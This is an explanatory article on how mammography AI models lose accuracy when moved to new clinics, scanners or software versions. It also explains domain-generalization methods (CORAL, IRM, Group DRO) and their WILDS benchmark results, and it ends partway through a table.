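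The drop from 83.0% to 75.8% is an imprecise measure of the shift, because the two scores come from different women. At NYU, 76% of biopsies were of benign breasts, compared with 10% in the South Australian dataset, and a benign lump is presumably harder to tell from cancer than a healthy breast is. The South Australian researchers also excluded women with implants, symptoms or earlier biopsies from the control group, and they note that this made the task easier than it is in practice.

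The retrained model is a fairer comparison because it was tested on the same 1,003 women. Koh and colleagues used the same approach with wheat photographs. The retrained image-only model scored 6.6 points higher than the unchanged one, which is most of the apparent 7.2-point drop. For the model with heatmaps, the gain was only 1.8 points. This comparison is still imperfect because the retrained models were trained on data from more women in total. Some of the gain might have appeared if NYU had trained its model on another 4,500 New Yorkers.

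When trained from random weights, the model with heatmaps did much better than the one without, reaching 85.9%. Without heatmaps, about 4,500 women were apparently too few for the network to learn the task, whereas NYU had pretrained its model on more than 100,000. The version with heatmaps still depended on New York data, because the researchers never retrained the network that makes the heatmaps. That network seems to have worked well in Australia anyway, perhaps because a lesion seen close up varies less between clinics than a whole mammogram does, but nobody tested that explanation.

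Even the best of these models, the retrained one with heatmaps, wrongly flagged about four in ten women without cancer when set to find more than 90% of cancers.

### Possible causes in South Australia

Image size was the only difference that the researchers varied and found to matter. The Australian images measured 5,355 by 4,915 pixels, and the unchanged NYU model did worse on them at full size than on versions halved or shrunk to NYU's size. The researchers used the NYU size for the main test, so the table shows the drop that remained after this correction.

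They also tried to correct the brightness with histogram matching, which changes an image's pixel values so that their distribution matches that of a reference image. This made performance significantly worse. However, they had only 16 sample images from NYU to use as references, so the failure does not rule out brightness as a cause.

Scanner differences are another plausible cause. The NYU training images all came from Hologic and Siemens machines, while the Australian images all came from Sectra and Philips machines. The two sets still looked subtly different after processing. The model did about equally well on Sectra and Philips images, but this is little evidence against a scanner effect, since neither make was in its training data.

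The scanners changed at the same time as the country, the patients and the source of the labels, so the study could not isolate the scanners' effect. NYU took its labels from the text of biopsy reports, while the Australian labels mostly came from tissue removed in surgery. The researchers thought differences in tumour types were unlikely to matter much. They suggested that the share of cancers invisible on mammograms might differ between the two populations, but did not measure that share.

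### How much performance other models lost

Other studies have found some far larger losses. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested three published models and three of their own in *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification*. The models were trained wholly or partly on a public collection of scanned X-ray films and tested on three other collections. *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* compared four systems' scores on new data with the scores their developers had reported.

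In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) trained five models on scanned American film mammograms and tested them on images from China, India and Britain.

The largest of these tests on real screening data was at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022) tested an ensemble that combines the scores of 11 models from a public competition. Those models were trained on data from women screened by Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Washington State. Other researchers had already tested the ensemble in Sweden.

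| Test | AUC on familiar data | AUC on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 88–95% for the published models, 71–79% for their own | 44–65% for all six |
| *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* | 26–36 points higher than on outside data | 53–69% |
| Gabbualoy and colleagues | 70–87% | 16.5–32 points lower |
| Hsu and colleagues | 90% | 92% in Sweden, 85% at UCLA |

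An AUC of 44% is worse than guessing. HealthExec, a trade publication, quotes Wang and colleagues' explanation that models trained on a limited dataset do badly when the patients, the disease and the imaging equipment are different. All three changed at once in their test.

The change from film to digital images cannot fully explain the drop in performance, because the British images that Gabbualoy and colleagues used were also scanned films, and every model's AUC still fell by at least 16.5 points on them. When the threshold was set to correctly clear 95% of women without cancer, the models found 31% to 47% of cancers in the American images, but only 11% to 22% in the others.

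Some older results may have been too optimistic even for data from the same source. Earlier researchers had reported performance on a selected part of CBIS-DDSM, the American film collection. *Robustness of Deep Networks for Mammography* tested publicly available models on the complete collection, where images varied widely in size and brightness, and AUC fell from 85% to about 70%. High accuracy on the easier cases therefore doesn't show how well a model will do on the rest of the same collection.

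Small tests can also leave it unclear whether performance fell at all. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested a model on 207 women from one outside source and 58 from another. The model was somewhat worse at identifying malignant lumps in these women, but the confidence intervals overlapped for all sites.

A model's score also doesn't show which parts of an image the model relied on. *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* also measured how much the area each system relied on overlapped with the actual lesion. The typical overlap ranged from 4% to 38% across systems. The system with the highest AUC had the lowest overlap, so it may have been using something other than the lesion, although methods for locating what a network relies on are imprecise.

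### A loss without a change of scanner maker

Hologic made all of the scanners at UCLA, and the earlier groups had used similar equipment. The ensemble still did worse at UCLA than in Washington, so a new make of scanner cannot have been the reason. It did better in Sweden than in Washington, so moving to another country does not always lower the score.

The women at UCLA were more ethnically diverse than the mostly White groups in Washington and Sweden. About 59% of the UCLA examinations with known ethnicity were of White women. Hsu and colleagues compared ethnic groups only after combining the ensemble's score with the radiologist's opinion. The combined AUC was similar across groups, but for Hispanic women the combination produced more false alarms than the radiologist alone. It correctly cleared 89.4% of Hispanic women without cancer, compared with 92.6% for the radiologist.

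The combination's clearest weakness was in women who had already had breast cancer. It found 59.6% of their new cancers, whereas the radiologists found 85.0%. Surgical scars can look like cancer on a mammogram, and most of the competition's models had been trained on datasets that usually contained no women with previous breast cancer. Importance weighting could do little to correct for their absence.

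These women accounted for only about 6% of examinations, so they may not explain the whole drop. Hsu and colleagues did not retrain the ensemble on UCLA mammograms, so they could not rule out that those mammograms were harder to read.

The AUC of 85% also makes the ensemble seem better than it was. When Hsu and colleagues set it to clear the same share of healthy women as the radiologists did (a specificity of 93.0%), it found 54.7% of cancers, while the radiologists found 82.6%. In the replication of public models, one network had an AUC of 84% on 11,440 British examinations, but at a specificity of 92% it found 53% of cancers, compared with 97% for radiologists.

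### Scanner makers and brightness

The effect of the scanner is easier to isolate when the country and screening programme stay the same. In *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography*, Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2022) trained eight detectors to find masses, or lumps, in British images from Hologic machines. They then tested the detectors on British images from three other makers' machines and on two Portuguese collections, INbreast and BCDR.

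The table gives the share of masses found when a detector averages 0.75 false alarms per image. Garrucho and colleagues measured this share separately for each group of images, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the losses. Faster R-CNN is an older convolutional detector, and Deformable DETR, the most robust of the eight detectors tested, uses a transformer.

| Images | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR | Deformable DETR with standardised brightness |
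|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic, Britain (same maker as training) | 90.2% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| Siemens, Britain | 88.9% | 96.4% | 93.1% |
| GE, Britain | 38.6% | 77.1% | 93.4% |
| Philips, Britain | 31.9% | 80.4% | 89.6% |
| INbreast, Portugal | 45.3% | 85.8% | 96.9% |
| BCDR, Portugal | 45.0% | 73.2% | 72.9% |

Both detectors worked almost as well on British Siemens images as on Hologic ones, but worse on GE and Philips images. The size of the drop also depended on the detector. Faster R-CNN lost more than half of its sensitivity on the GE images, while Deformable DETR lost less than a fifth.

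The last column gives evidence about what caused the drop. Garrucho and colleagues learned a standard distribution of brightness from the training images, then adjusted each image so that similar tissue would have similar brightness. This recovered most of the loss on GE and INbreast images and more than half on Philips ones, so differences in brightness and contrast probably caused much of the drop for this detector. The failed correction in South Australia does not contradict this, because it used a different method and a handful of reference images.

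Standardising brightness did not improve results on BCDR, where the masses differed from those in the training images. In BCDR, 15% of masses were under 5 millimetres across, compared with under 1% in the training images, and 55% were benign, compared with 9%. One of the improved detectors found only 28% of the smallest masses in BCDR. It found most of them after further training on a fifth of BCDR's images, although the same kind of training slightly reduced performance on some other collections.

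The comparison between scanner makers in the British data is limited because only 85 masses came from GE machines and different women were scanned on each make. Results also differed greatly between BCDR and INbreast, although both came from Siemens machines, so knowing the maker is not enough to predict how a detector will perform.

### One commercial system on three machines

The detectors in that experiment had learned from fewer than 3,000 images, but commercial systems with far more training data can have the same problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from six sites in one Swiss screening programme. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. According to an executive at its maker, iCAD, the system learned from about 6 million images from more than 100 sites, mostly taken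 on Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

Blum and colleagues looked for the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, first for all three types of machine together and then for each type separately.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Mammograms flagged, common threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
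| Cancers flagged, common threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Cancers flagged, separate thresholds | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Cancers found by radiologists without AI | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

The system gave much lower scores to images from Philips machines. The gap was still about ten points after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. At the common threshold, the system missed 12 of the 35 cancers imaged on Philips machines.

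With a lower threshold for Philips, the model found four more of those cancers but still missed eight, so its scores were probably worse at separating cancer from healthy tissue, not just lower. This is uncertain because there were only 35 cancers. Blum and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same women on whom they measured the results, which tends to make the results look better than they would be on new women.

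The radiologists found 94.3% of the cancers on Philips machines, so the images do not seem to have been unusually hard for people to read. This figure somewhat overstates the radiologists' accuracy, because it counts only cancers that they found at screening or that came to light within a year. But the same rule applied to all three machines, and only the AI did markedly worse on Philips.

Blum and colleagues think the likely reason is that the system was trained on few Philips images. They could not check this, because iCAD has not published details of the training data. Philips machines also took about half of the Australian images, and NYU's model was trained on no images from that make. This suggests that unfamiliar machines may be the cause, but a difference in image processing or in how staff position the breast could also produce the pattern.

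### A software upgrade in Scotland

In 2023, researchers in north-east Scotland reported a case in which the images changed while the clinic, the machines and the AI stayed the same. They tested Mia, a commercial AI system, on 55,916 routine screenings, all taken on five Hologic machines of the same model. Mia's developer had trained it on images from Hologic and three other makers, but had not evaluated it on this Hologic model.

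Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 95%. But at the threshold its developer had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, whereas the screening service recalled 5.0%. If a new machine raises every score, the AUC stays the same, but many more women score above a fixed threshold.

The researchers then tried a threshold chosen for the site, and noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the machines at different dates. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new. The first radiologist to read each mammogram recalled women at about the same rate as before.

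This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between countries, because a change in patients or staff could explain the result only if it coincided with four separate upgrades. The upgrade included several changes that could affect the images, and the researchers did not establish which of them mattered.

With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, and it would still have flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening. The first radiologist recalled 5.4% of women and flagged 86.1% of those cancers. Correcting the threshold removed most of the false alarms, but Mia still recalled more than twice as many women as the radiologist did.

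### When data from elsewhere made a model worse

Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, found that broadening a model's training data with images from elsewhere can make it perform worse. They began with 5,997 examinations from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. Only 149 were positive, so they added abnormal cases from two public collections, one of digital images from China and one of scanned films from the United States. They always tested on the same held-out Canadian images.

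| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian only | 73.7% | 66% | 66% |
| With Chinese cases added | 64.4% | 55% | 63% |
| With American cases added | 64.0% | 55% | 66% |
| With both added | 62.0% | 53% | 66% |

One possible reason is shortcut learning, as with the early COVID-19 models. The added images were all abnormal, and every normal image came from Canada, so a model could partly predict the label by recognising the collection. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues found that the same pretrained network could tell the collections apart with an AUC of 99.98%, even after all the images were processed identically.

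Another of their results counts against this explanation. They tested the models on mixtures of Canadian normal images and abnormal images from both Canada and abroad. A model that treated foreign images as abnormal should have scored well on this test, but the AUC was only about 65%. Unless foreign images were a very small part of the abnormal cases, the models cannot have relied much on the shortcut, even though it was available.

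The added cases may instead have trained the model to detect obvious lesions and overlook subtle ones. Most lesions in the public collections are easy to see, while those in a screening programme are often faint.

The experiment was small, with about 30 positive examinations in the test set, and Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained only the last layer of the network. But mixing sources also brought no benefit in an earlier experiment. In *Impact of multi-source data augmentation on performance of convolutional neural networks* (2023), models trained on 2,414 digital mammograms had AUCs of 85% to 90%. Adding film images roughly doubled the training set, but the resulting AUCs were 85% to 87%.

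Neither result shows that training on more hospitals is generally harmful. Both experiments pooled images without methods for handling differences between sources, such as adapting a model across scanners or training it to ignore the source. The Canadian experiment also added only abnormal cases. Adding both normal and abnormal images from each new clinic would have made the clinic a much poorer clue to the label.

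### Good results outside the training clinics

Some mammography models do work well in new places. The South Australian researchers cite a 2021 model by Lotter and colleagues, which had an AUC of 95.6% in an outside test, as evidence that well-trained models can generalise across populations and makes of scanner. They suggest that with enough training examples, local retraining might bring little or no further benefit. However, AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that a team led by Lotter found that the settings used to take a mammogram affect the performance of both AI and radiologists.

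The best evidence that AI support benefits patients comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026). Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without AI detected 73.8%, and AI support did not increase false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

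Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) note in *TRUST* that the trial also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. They add that such results come from particular populations, workflows and thresholds. A clinic with other scanners or another threshold would still need to check its own results.

The trial compared two ways of reading mammograms in the same screening programme. It did not compare the AI's accuracy there with its accuracy on its training data, so unlike the failed transfers, it does not show whether the AI lost any performance. A model can lose several points of AUC in a new clinic and still help if it was good enough to begin with.

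Many of the models that failed badly were also much weaker to begin with. Wang and colleagues used a public collection of 2,620 film cases from the 1990s, whereas developers of commercial systems can train on millions of images from many clinics. More varied training data probably explain some of the difference, but they don't guarantee good performance. ProFound AI was trained on a large and varied dataset and still did poorly on Philips machines.

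Radiologists can also make up for a model's mistakes. In the UCLA test, the ensemble's AUC was five points lower than in Washington. When Hsu and colleagues combined it with the radiologist's opinion, the AUC was 93.5%, almost the same as the 94% in Washington and Sweden. The combination did no better than the UCLA radiologists alone, so their opinions hid the ensemble's drop in performance, and the AI added little.

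*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system in Britain and found both a benefit and a distribution shift. The study first applied the system to 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both figures are low partly because the 39-month follow-up included cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. The system correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer and the radiologist 95.2%, a difference within the margin set in advance.

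The system then ran on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without influencing care. It had outperformed the first radiologist in the earlier test, but the live data had shifted enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting.

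## Training methods that use domain labels

The mammography experiments that mixed data from several sources pooled the images without using domain labels. Other researchers use these labels during training, hoping that differences between the training domains will show which features are reliable. Three methods represent the main approaches. CORAL makes features similar across domains, IRM is designed to find features that relate to the label in the same way in every domain, and Group DRO gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss. Koh and colleagues tested all three on WILDS and found that none was clearly better than ERM except on the online comments.

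### A bound on the error in a new domain

Much of the work on making domains look alike starts from a theorem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a task with two classes, a training domain and a new domain. For every classifier $h$ in a family $\mathcal{F}$, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + J$$

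Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in each domain. The distance $d$ depends on how often pairs of classifiers disagree:

$$d = 2\max_{h,h' \in \mathcal{F}} \left|\,P_{\text{train}}\left[h(x) \neq h'(x)\right] - P_{\text{new}}\left[h(x) \neq h'(x)\right]\right|$$

The last term, $J$, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of error rates across the two domains that any single classifier in the family achieves.

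Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of training images, and the rate at which any two classifiers in the family disagree changes by at most 10 percentage points between the two hospitals. Suppose the classifier with the lowest combined error has an error of 2% at one hospital and 3% at the other. The first classifier's error at the new hospital is then at most 5 + 10 + (2 + 3) = 20%.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. At the new hospital, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most $d/2$ more often there than at the training hospital, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

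A developer can estimate $d$ from unlabelled data alone. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the distance is small. But $J$ depends on the new domain's labels, which a developer usually doesn't have.

### Why similar features are not enough

A neural network first turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and then classifies the features. The bound seems to suggest training the network so that its features have the same distribution in both domains, which makes $d$ zero, while keeping the training error low. This is appealing because, as *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains, inputs such as images often contain information that distinguishes the domains but is irrelevant to the label, and removing it brings the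 domains closer together.

The recipe can fail completely because it ignores $J$. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if the input is above −0.5. New inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if the input is below 1.5. The rule "1 if the input is between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no mistakes in either domain.

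If the network adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every new one, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is zero. But the label is 1 above 0.5 in the training domain and 1 below 0.5 in the new one. For any feature value, a classifier's answer is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its two error rates always add up to 100%, so matching the features has raised $J$ from 0 to 1. A model with 2% error in the training domain has 98% error in the new one.

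The same thing happens in a milder form whenever a class is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose half of the patches at one hospital show tumour and 10% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of patches at both. If it flags 50%, for example, at least 40% of its answers at the second hospital are wrong. Whatever share it flags, its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers features that match only approximately. They saw a similar effect when they trained a network on handwritten and printed digits to hide which dataset a digit came from. Its accuracy on the new dataset rose quickly and then slowly declined, although its training accuracy kept rising.

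*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a general trade-off in discarding information, which leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. This can lower the distance between domains, because the distance is a maximum over classifiers, but it can also raise the joint error, because that is a minimum over them.

Domain generalization is harder still, because the method has no data from the new domain. It can only compare the training domains and assume that what they share will also hold in the new one.

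### CORAL

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty for differences in how features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define it for a labelled domain $A$, an unlabelled domain $B$ and a network with $p$ features:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{4p^2}\,\lVert C_A - C_B\rVert_F^2$$

Each covariance matrix $C$ has one entry for every pair of features. The entry is large and positive if the two features tend to be high together. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. Without the ordinary loss, the network could bring the penalty to zero by giving every image the same features.

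Sun and Saenko tested the method on pictures of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon product listings, a good camera and a webcam. They trained on labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from another. Average accuracy over the six combinations was 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for the same network without adaptation.

WILDS uses a version for several labelled domains, which compares the feature means $\mu$ as well as the covariances. Apart from scaling constants, it minimises

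$$\text{average loss} + \lambda \sum_{d<d'} \left(\lVert \mu_d - \mu_{d'}\rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_{d'}\rVert_F^2\right)$$

Means and covariances do not fully describe a distribution, and *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method may miss more complex structure. More importantly, the penalty does not use the labels the model is trained to predict, so it does not distinguish useful features from spurious ones.

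Suppose the earlier example of cell shape and stain colour has two training hospitals with equal numbers of images. Colour predicts the label correctly in 97% of images at hospital A and 93% at hospital B, but still in only 50% at a new hospital. Shape is still correct in 90% of images everywhere. ERM follows colour because it is correct in 95% of the training images.

If both features take the values +1 and −1, their means are zero at both hospitals, but their covariance is 0.75 at A and 0.69 at B. The network can remove this difference by dropping either feature. Dropping colour lowers training accuracy from 95% to 90%, while dropping shape leaves it at 95%. Keeping colour therefore gives a lower ordinary loss, and the model fails at the new hospital as the ERM model does.

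### IRM

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares how features relate to the label across domains. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method with pictures of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on green pasture and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies between countries, so a model should discard it. The model can use a cow's shape instead, because shape is a reliable sign in both countries.

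Let $\Phi$ be the part of the network that computes features and $w$ the classifier that uses them. IRM looks for the lowest total loss over the training domains, on one condition:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{d} R_d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_d(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ in every domain } d$$

$R_d$ is the average loss in domain $d$. The condition means that refitting the classifier to one hospital's images alone would not improve it for that hospital.

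In the two-hospital example, the best weight for colour on its own is 3.5 at A, the log-odds of being right 97% of the time, and 2.6 at B. Colour breaks the condition because its best weight differs between the hospitals. The best weight for shape is 2.2 at both, which satisfies the condition, so IRM relies on shape and is 90% accurate at the new hospital.

Checking the condition exactly would mean refitting the classifier in every domain at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

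$$\sum_{d} \left[ R_d(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_d(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2 \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ makes the prediction, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. The gradient measures how much the loss in one domain would change if every prediction became slightly more or less confident. The gradient is zero when the confidence is right for that domain. A model that uses only colour is 95% confident, which is too low for hospital A and too high for hospital B, so the penalty is positive at both.

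The choice of $\lambda$ matters. In this example, a model that uses only shape has a lower total than one that uses only colour if $\lambda$ is above about 37. Below that, the model that uses colour has the lower total despite the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues also show why matching features can be the wrong goal. In their example, a cause $x_1$ influences an outcome $y$, which in turn influences a measurement $x_2$. The variance of the cause is 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second. Predicting the outcome from the cause alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains. Predicting it from both inputs gives the measurement a best coefficient of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, so ERM relies mostly on the measurement and fails if the measurement changes. A method that matches feature distributions would penalise the cause because its variance differs between domains,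 even though only the cause has a stable relation to the outcome.

### IRM with too few domains

IRM assumes that the training domains differ enough to expose every spurious feature. If colour predicted the label correctly in 97% of images at both hospitals, it would satisfy IRM's condition as well as shape does.

Two spurious features can also satisfy IRM's condition when added together, even if neither does alone. Suppose colour is right in 97% of images at hospital A and 93% at B, while image sharpness is right in 93% at A and 97% at B. When both features point to a tumour, the chance of a tumour is the same at both hospitals, because swapping the two percentages doesn't change it. When the features disagree, their sum gives no information at either hospital.

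A model that uses this sum together with shape therefore satisfies the condition exactly. It is 98.8% accurate at both training hospitals, so IRM selects it over the model that uses only shape. Its accuracy drops to 70% at a new hospital where colour and sharpness are each right half of the time. Adding a third training hospital, where colour is right in 95% of images and sharpness in 85%, would show that the sum is unstable.

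Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM can fail this way in a linear model unless the training domains outnumber the spurious features. For more flexible models, they showed that a solution can come very close to satisfying IRM on the training domains and still behave like ERM on data that differ from those domains.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that in the linear case, each training domain adds one equation that the model's weights must satisfy. Three hospitals give three equations, while a network may have hundreds of features. Intuitively, then, a great many models satisfy all three equations.

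### Group DRO

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_{f} \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

A group can be a domain, such as a hospital, or a combination of a domain and a label, such as toxic comments that mention a particular religion. Koh and colleagues adapted the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, which keeps a weight $q_g$ for each of the $G$ groups:

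1. Start with equal weights, $q_g = 1/G$.
2. Draw a batch of examples, giving every group the same chance of selection, and compute each group's average loss $L_g$.
3. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network to lower the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$, and return to step 2.

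Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After one step, their weights change from 0.50 each to 0.48 and 0.52. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would be 0.31 and 0.69. In practice, the second group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights settle when neither group's loss can be reduced without raising the worst loss.

A large network can eventually fit almost every training example in every group. Reweighting the groups then has little effect because almost no training loss remains, so Koh and colleagues stopped training early.

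Whether Group DRO removes a spurious feature depends on the choice of groups. With the two hospitals as groups, a model that classifies by colour is wrong on 7% of images at the hospital where it does worse, and a model that classifies by shape is wrong on 10% at both, so Group DRO picks the colour model. The general reason, given by Arjovsky and colleagues, is that under mild conditions, minimising the worst domain's loss is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the domains' losses. The colour model has lower error than the shape model at both hospitals, so its weighted average error is lower under any weights.

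Suppose instead that the groups are the four combinations of tumour or normal with dark or light stain. A model that predicts tumour whenever the stain is dark misses every lightly stained tumour, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The model that uses shape is 90% accurate in all four groups, so Group DRO selects it. But someone has to know that colour is the problem and label the images by stain.

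### The comparison on WILDS

Koh and colleagues trained all three methods on the WILDS datasets and used the same out-of-distribution validation data to set the penalties and decide when to stop training. The table uses the benchmark's official metrics, and higher values are better.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
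| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

The ERM score on GlobalWheat differs slightly from the earlier one because the test set is slightly different. CORAL and IRM have no GlobalWheat scores because they are hard to apply to object detection.

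ERM had the highest score on eight of the ten datasets. Some of its leads, such as those on FMoW and Amazon, are about as small as the variation between training runs, but IRM scored less than a third as much as ERM on RxRx1 and about half as much on iWildCam. Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual way of estimating IRM's penalty is biased when a domain has few examples, as many iWildCam cameras do. Outside CivilComments, the only gain over ERM is CORAL's 1.8-point lead on iWildCam, which is based on three runs per method.

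On Camelyon17, the validation results gave no sign that CORAL would fail at the test hospital. CORAL was more accurate than ERM at the training hospitals (95.4% against 93.2%) and at the validation hospital (86.2% against 84.9%), but about 11 points less accurate at the test hospital. With ten runs of each method, that difference is more than three standard errors. IRM was six points less accurate than ERM at the test hospital, though this difference is less certain, and Group DRO was two points less accurate, which could easily be chance.

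This result may be due to having only three training hospitals, because the penalty can remove only the differences among those three, and the test hospital has a make of scanner that none of them used. Unequal label proportions cannot be the reason, because half of the patches at every hospital show tumour. On iWildCam, where the mix of species varies greatly between cameras, CORAL did slightly better than ERM.

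### Why CivilComments was the exception

CivilComments is the only WILDS dataset with a pure subpopulation shift, so lowering the loss of the worst training group directly improves what the benchmark measures. This does not hold in domain generalization, where the test domains are new. On Camelyon17, for example, Group DRO concentrates on the hardest of the three training hospitals, which may have little in common with the test hospital.

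Models on FMoW are also evaluated by their performance on the worst of several known groups. But the ERM model did badly in Africa only on later images, so a method that concentrates on the worst training region would not have been led to favour Africa.

Even on CivilComments, most of the gain came from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, which is simpler than Group DRO and helped ERM almost as much.

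| Training on CivilComments | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| ERM, toxic and non-toxic balanced | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, toxic and non-toxic as groups | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| ERM, four groups balanced | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| CORAL, four groups | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| IRM, four groups | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO, four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

The comments fall into four groups, according to whether they are toxic and whether they mention Black people. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments accounts for 13.2 points of the 14-point gap between Group DRO and ERM, and the remaining 0.8 is well within the variation between runs.

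The gains from CORAL and IRM came entirely from balancing. Both methods sampled the four groups equally and scored about the same as ERM with that sampling and no penalty. Tuning also selected the lowest penalty strength tried for each method. Group DRO scored 3.8 points higher than ERM on the same four balanced groups, so adjusting the weights during training had some benefit over fixing them in advance. Group DRO slightly improved accuracy on comments mentioning Black people but reduced it for some other groups, including harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

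Balancing the labels is not a general remedy either. On iWildCam, giving every species equal weight lowered ERM's score from 31.0 to 26.2.

### Tuning and the strength of the baseline

The WILDS results agreed with those of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which had tested many published methods under the same conditions on the older image datasets of DomainBed. ERM was hard to beat when it was tuned as carefully as the other methods. Earlier papers had often compared a well-tuned new method with a carelessly tuned baseline, and test conditions had varied between papers.

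CORAL and IRM may also need better tuning. They have all of ERM's settings plus a penalty strength, so the same amount of searching covers their options less thoroughly. However, better tuning helps ERM too, as Irie and colleagues found on FMoW.

A recent experiment on mammograms shows how much the baseline matters. In *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets*, Vo, Zare and colleagues (2025) trained models on five collections from the United States, Portugal and Cyprus and tested them on images from Egypt and Sweden. They compared IRM, VREx (which penalises the variance of the loss across domains) and two versions of ERM. One version of ERM was fully tuned, and the other was the IRM program with its penalty set to zero, the usual baseline in papers on invariant learning.

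| AUC | ResNet34, Egypt | ResNet34, Sweden | ConvNeXt, Egypt | ConvNeXt, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
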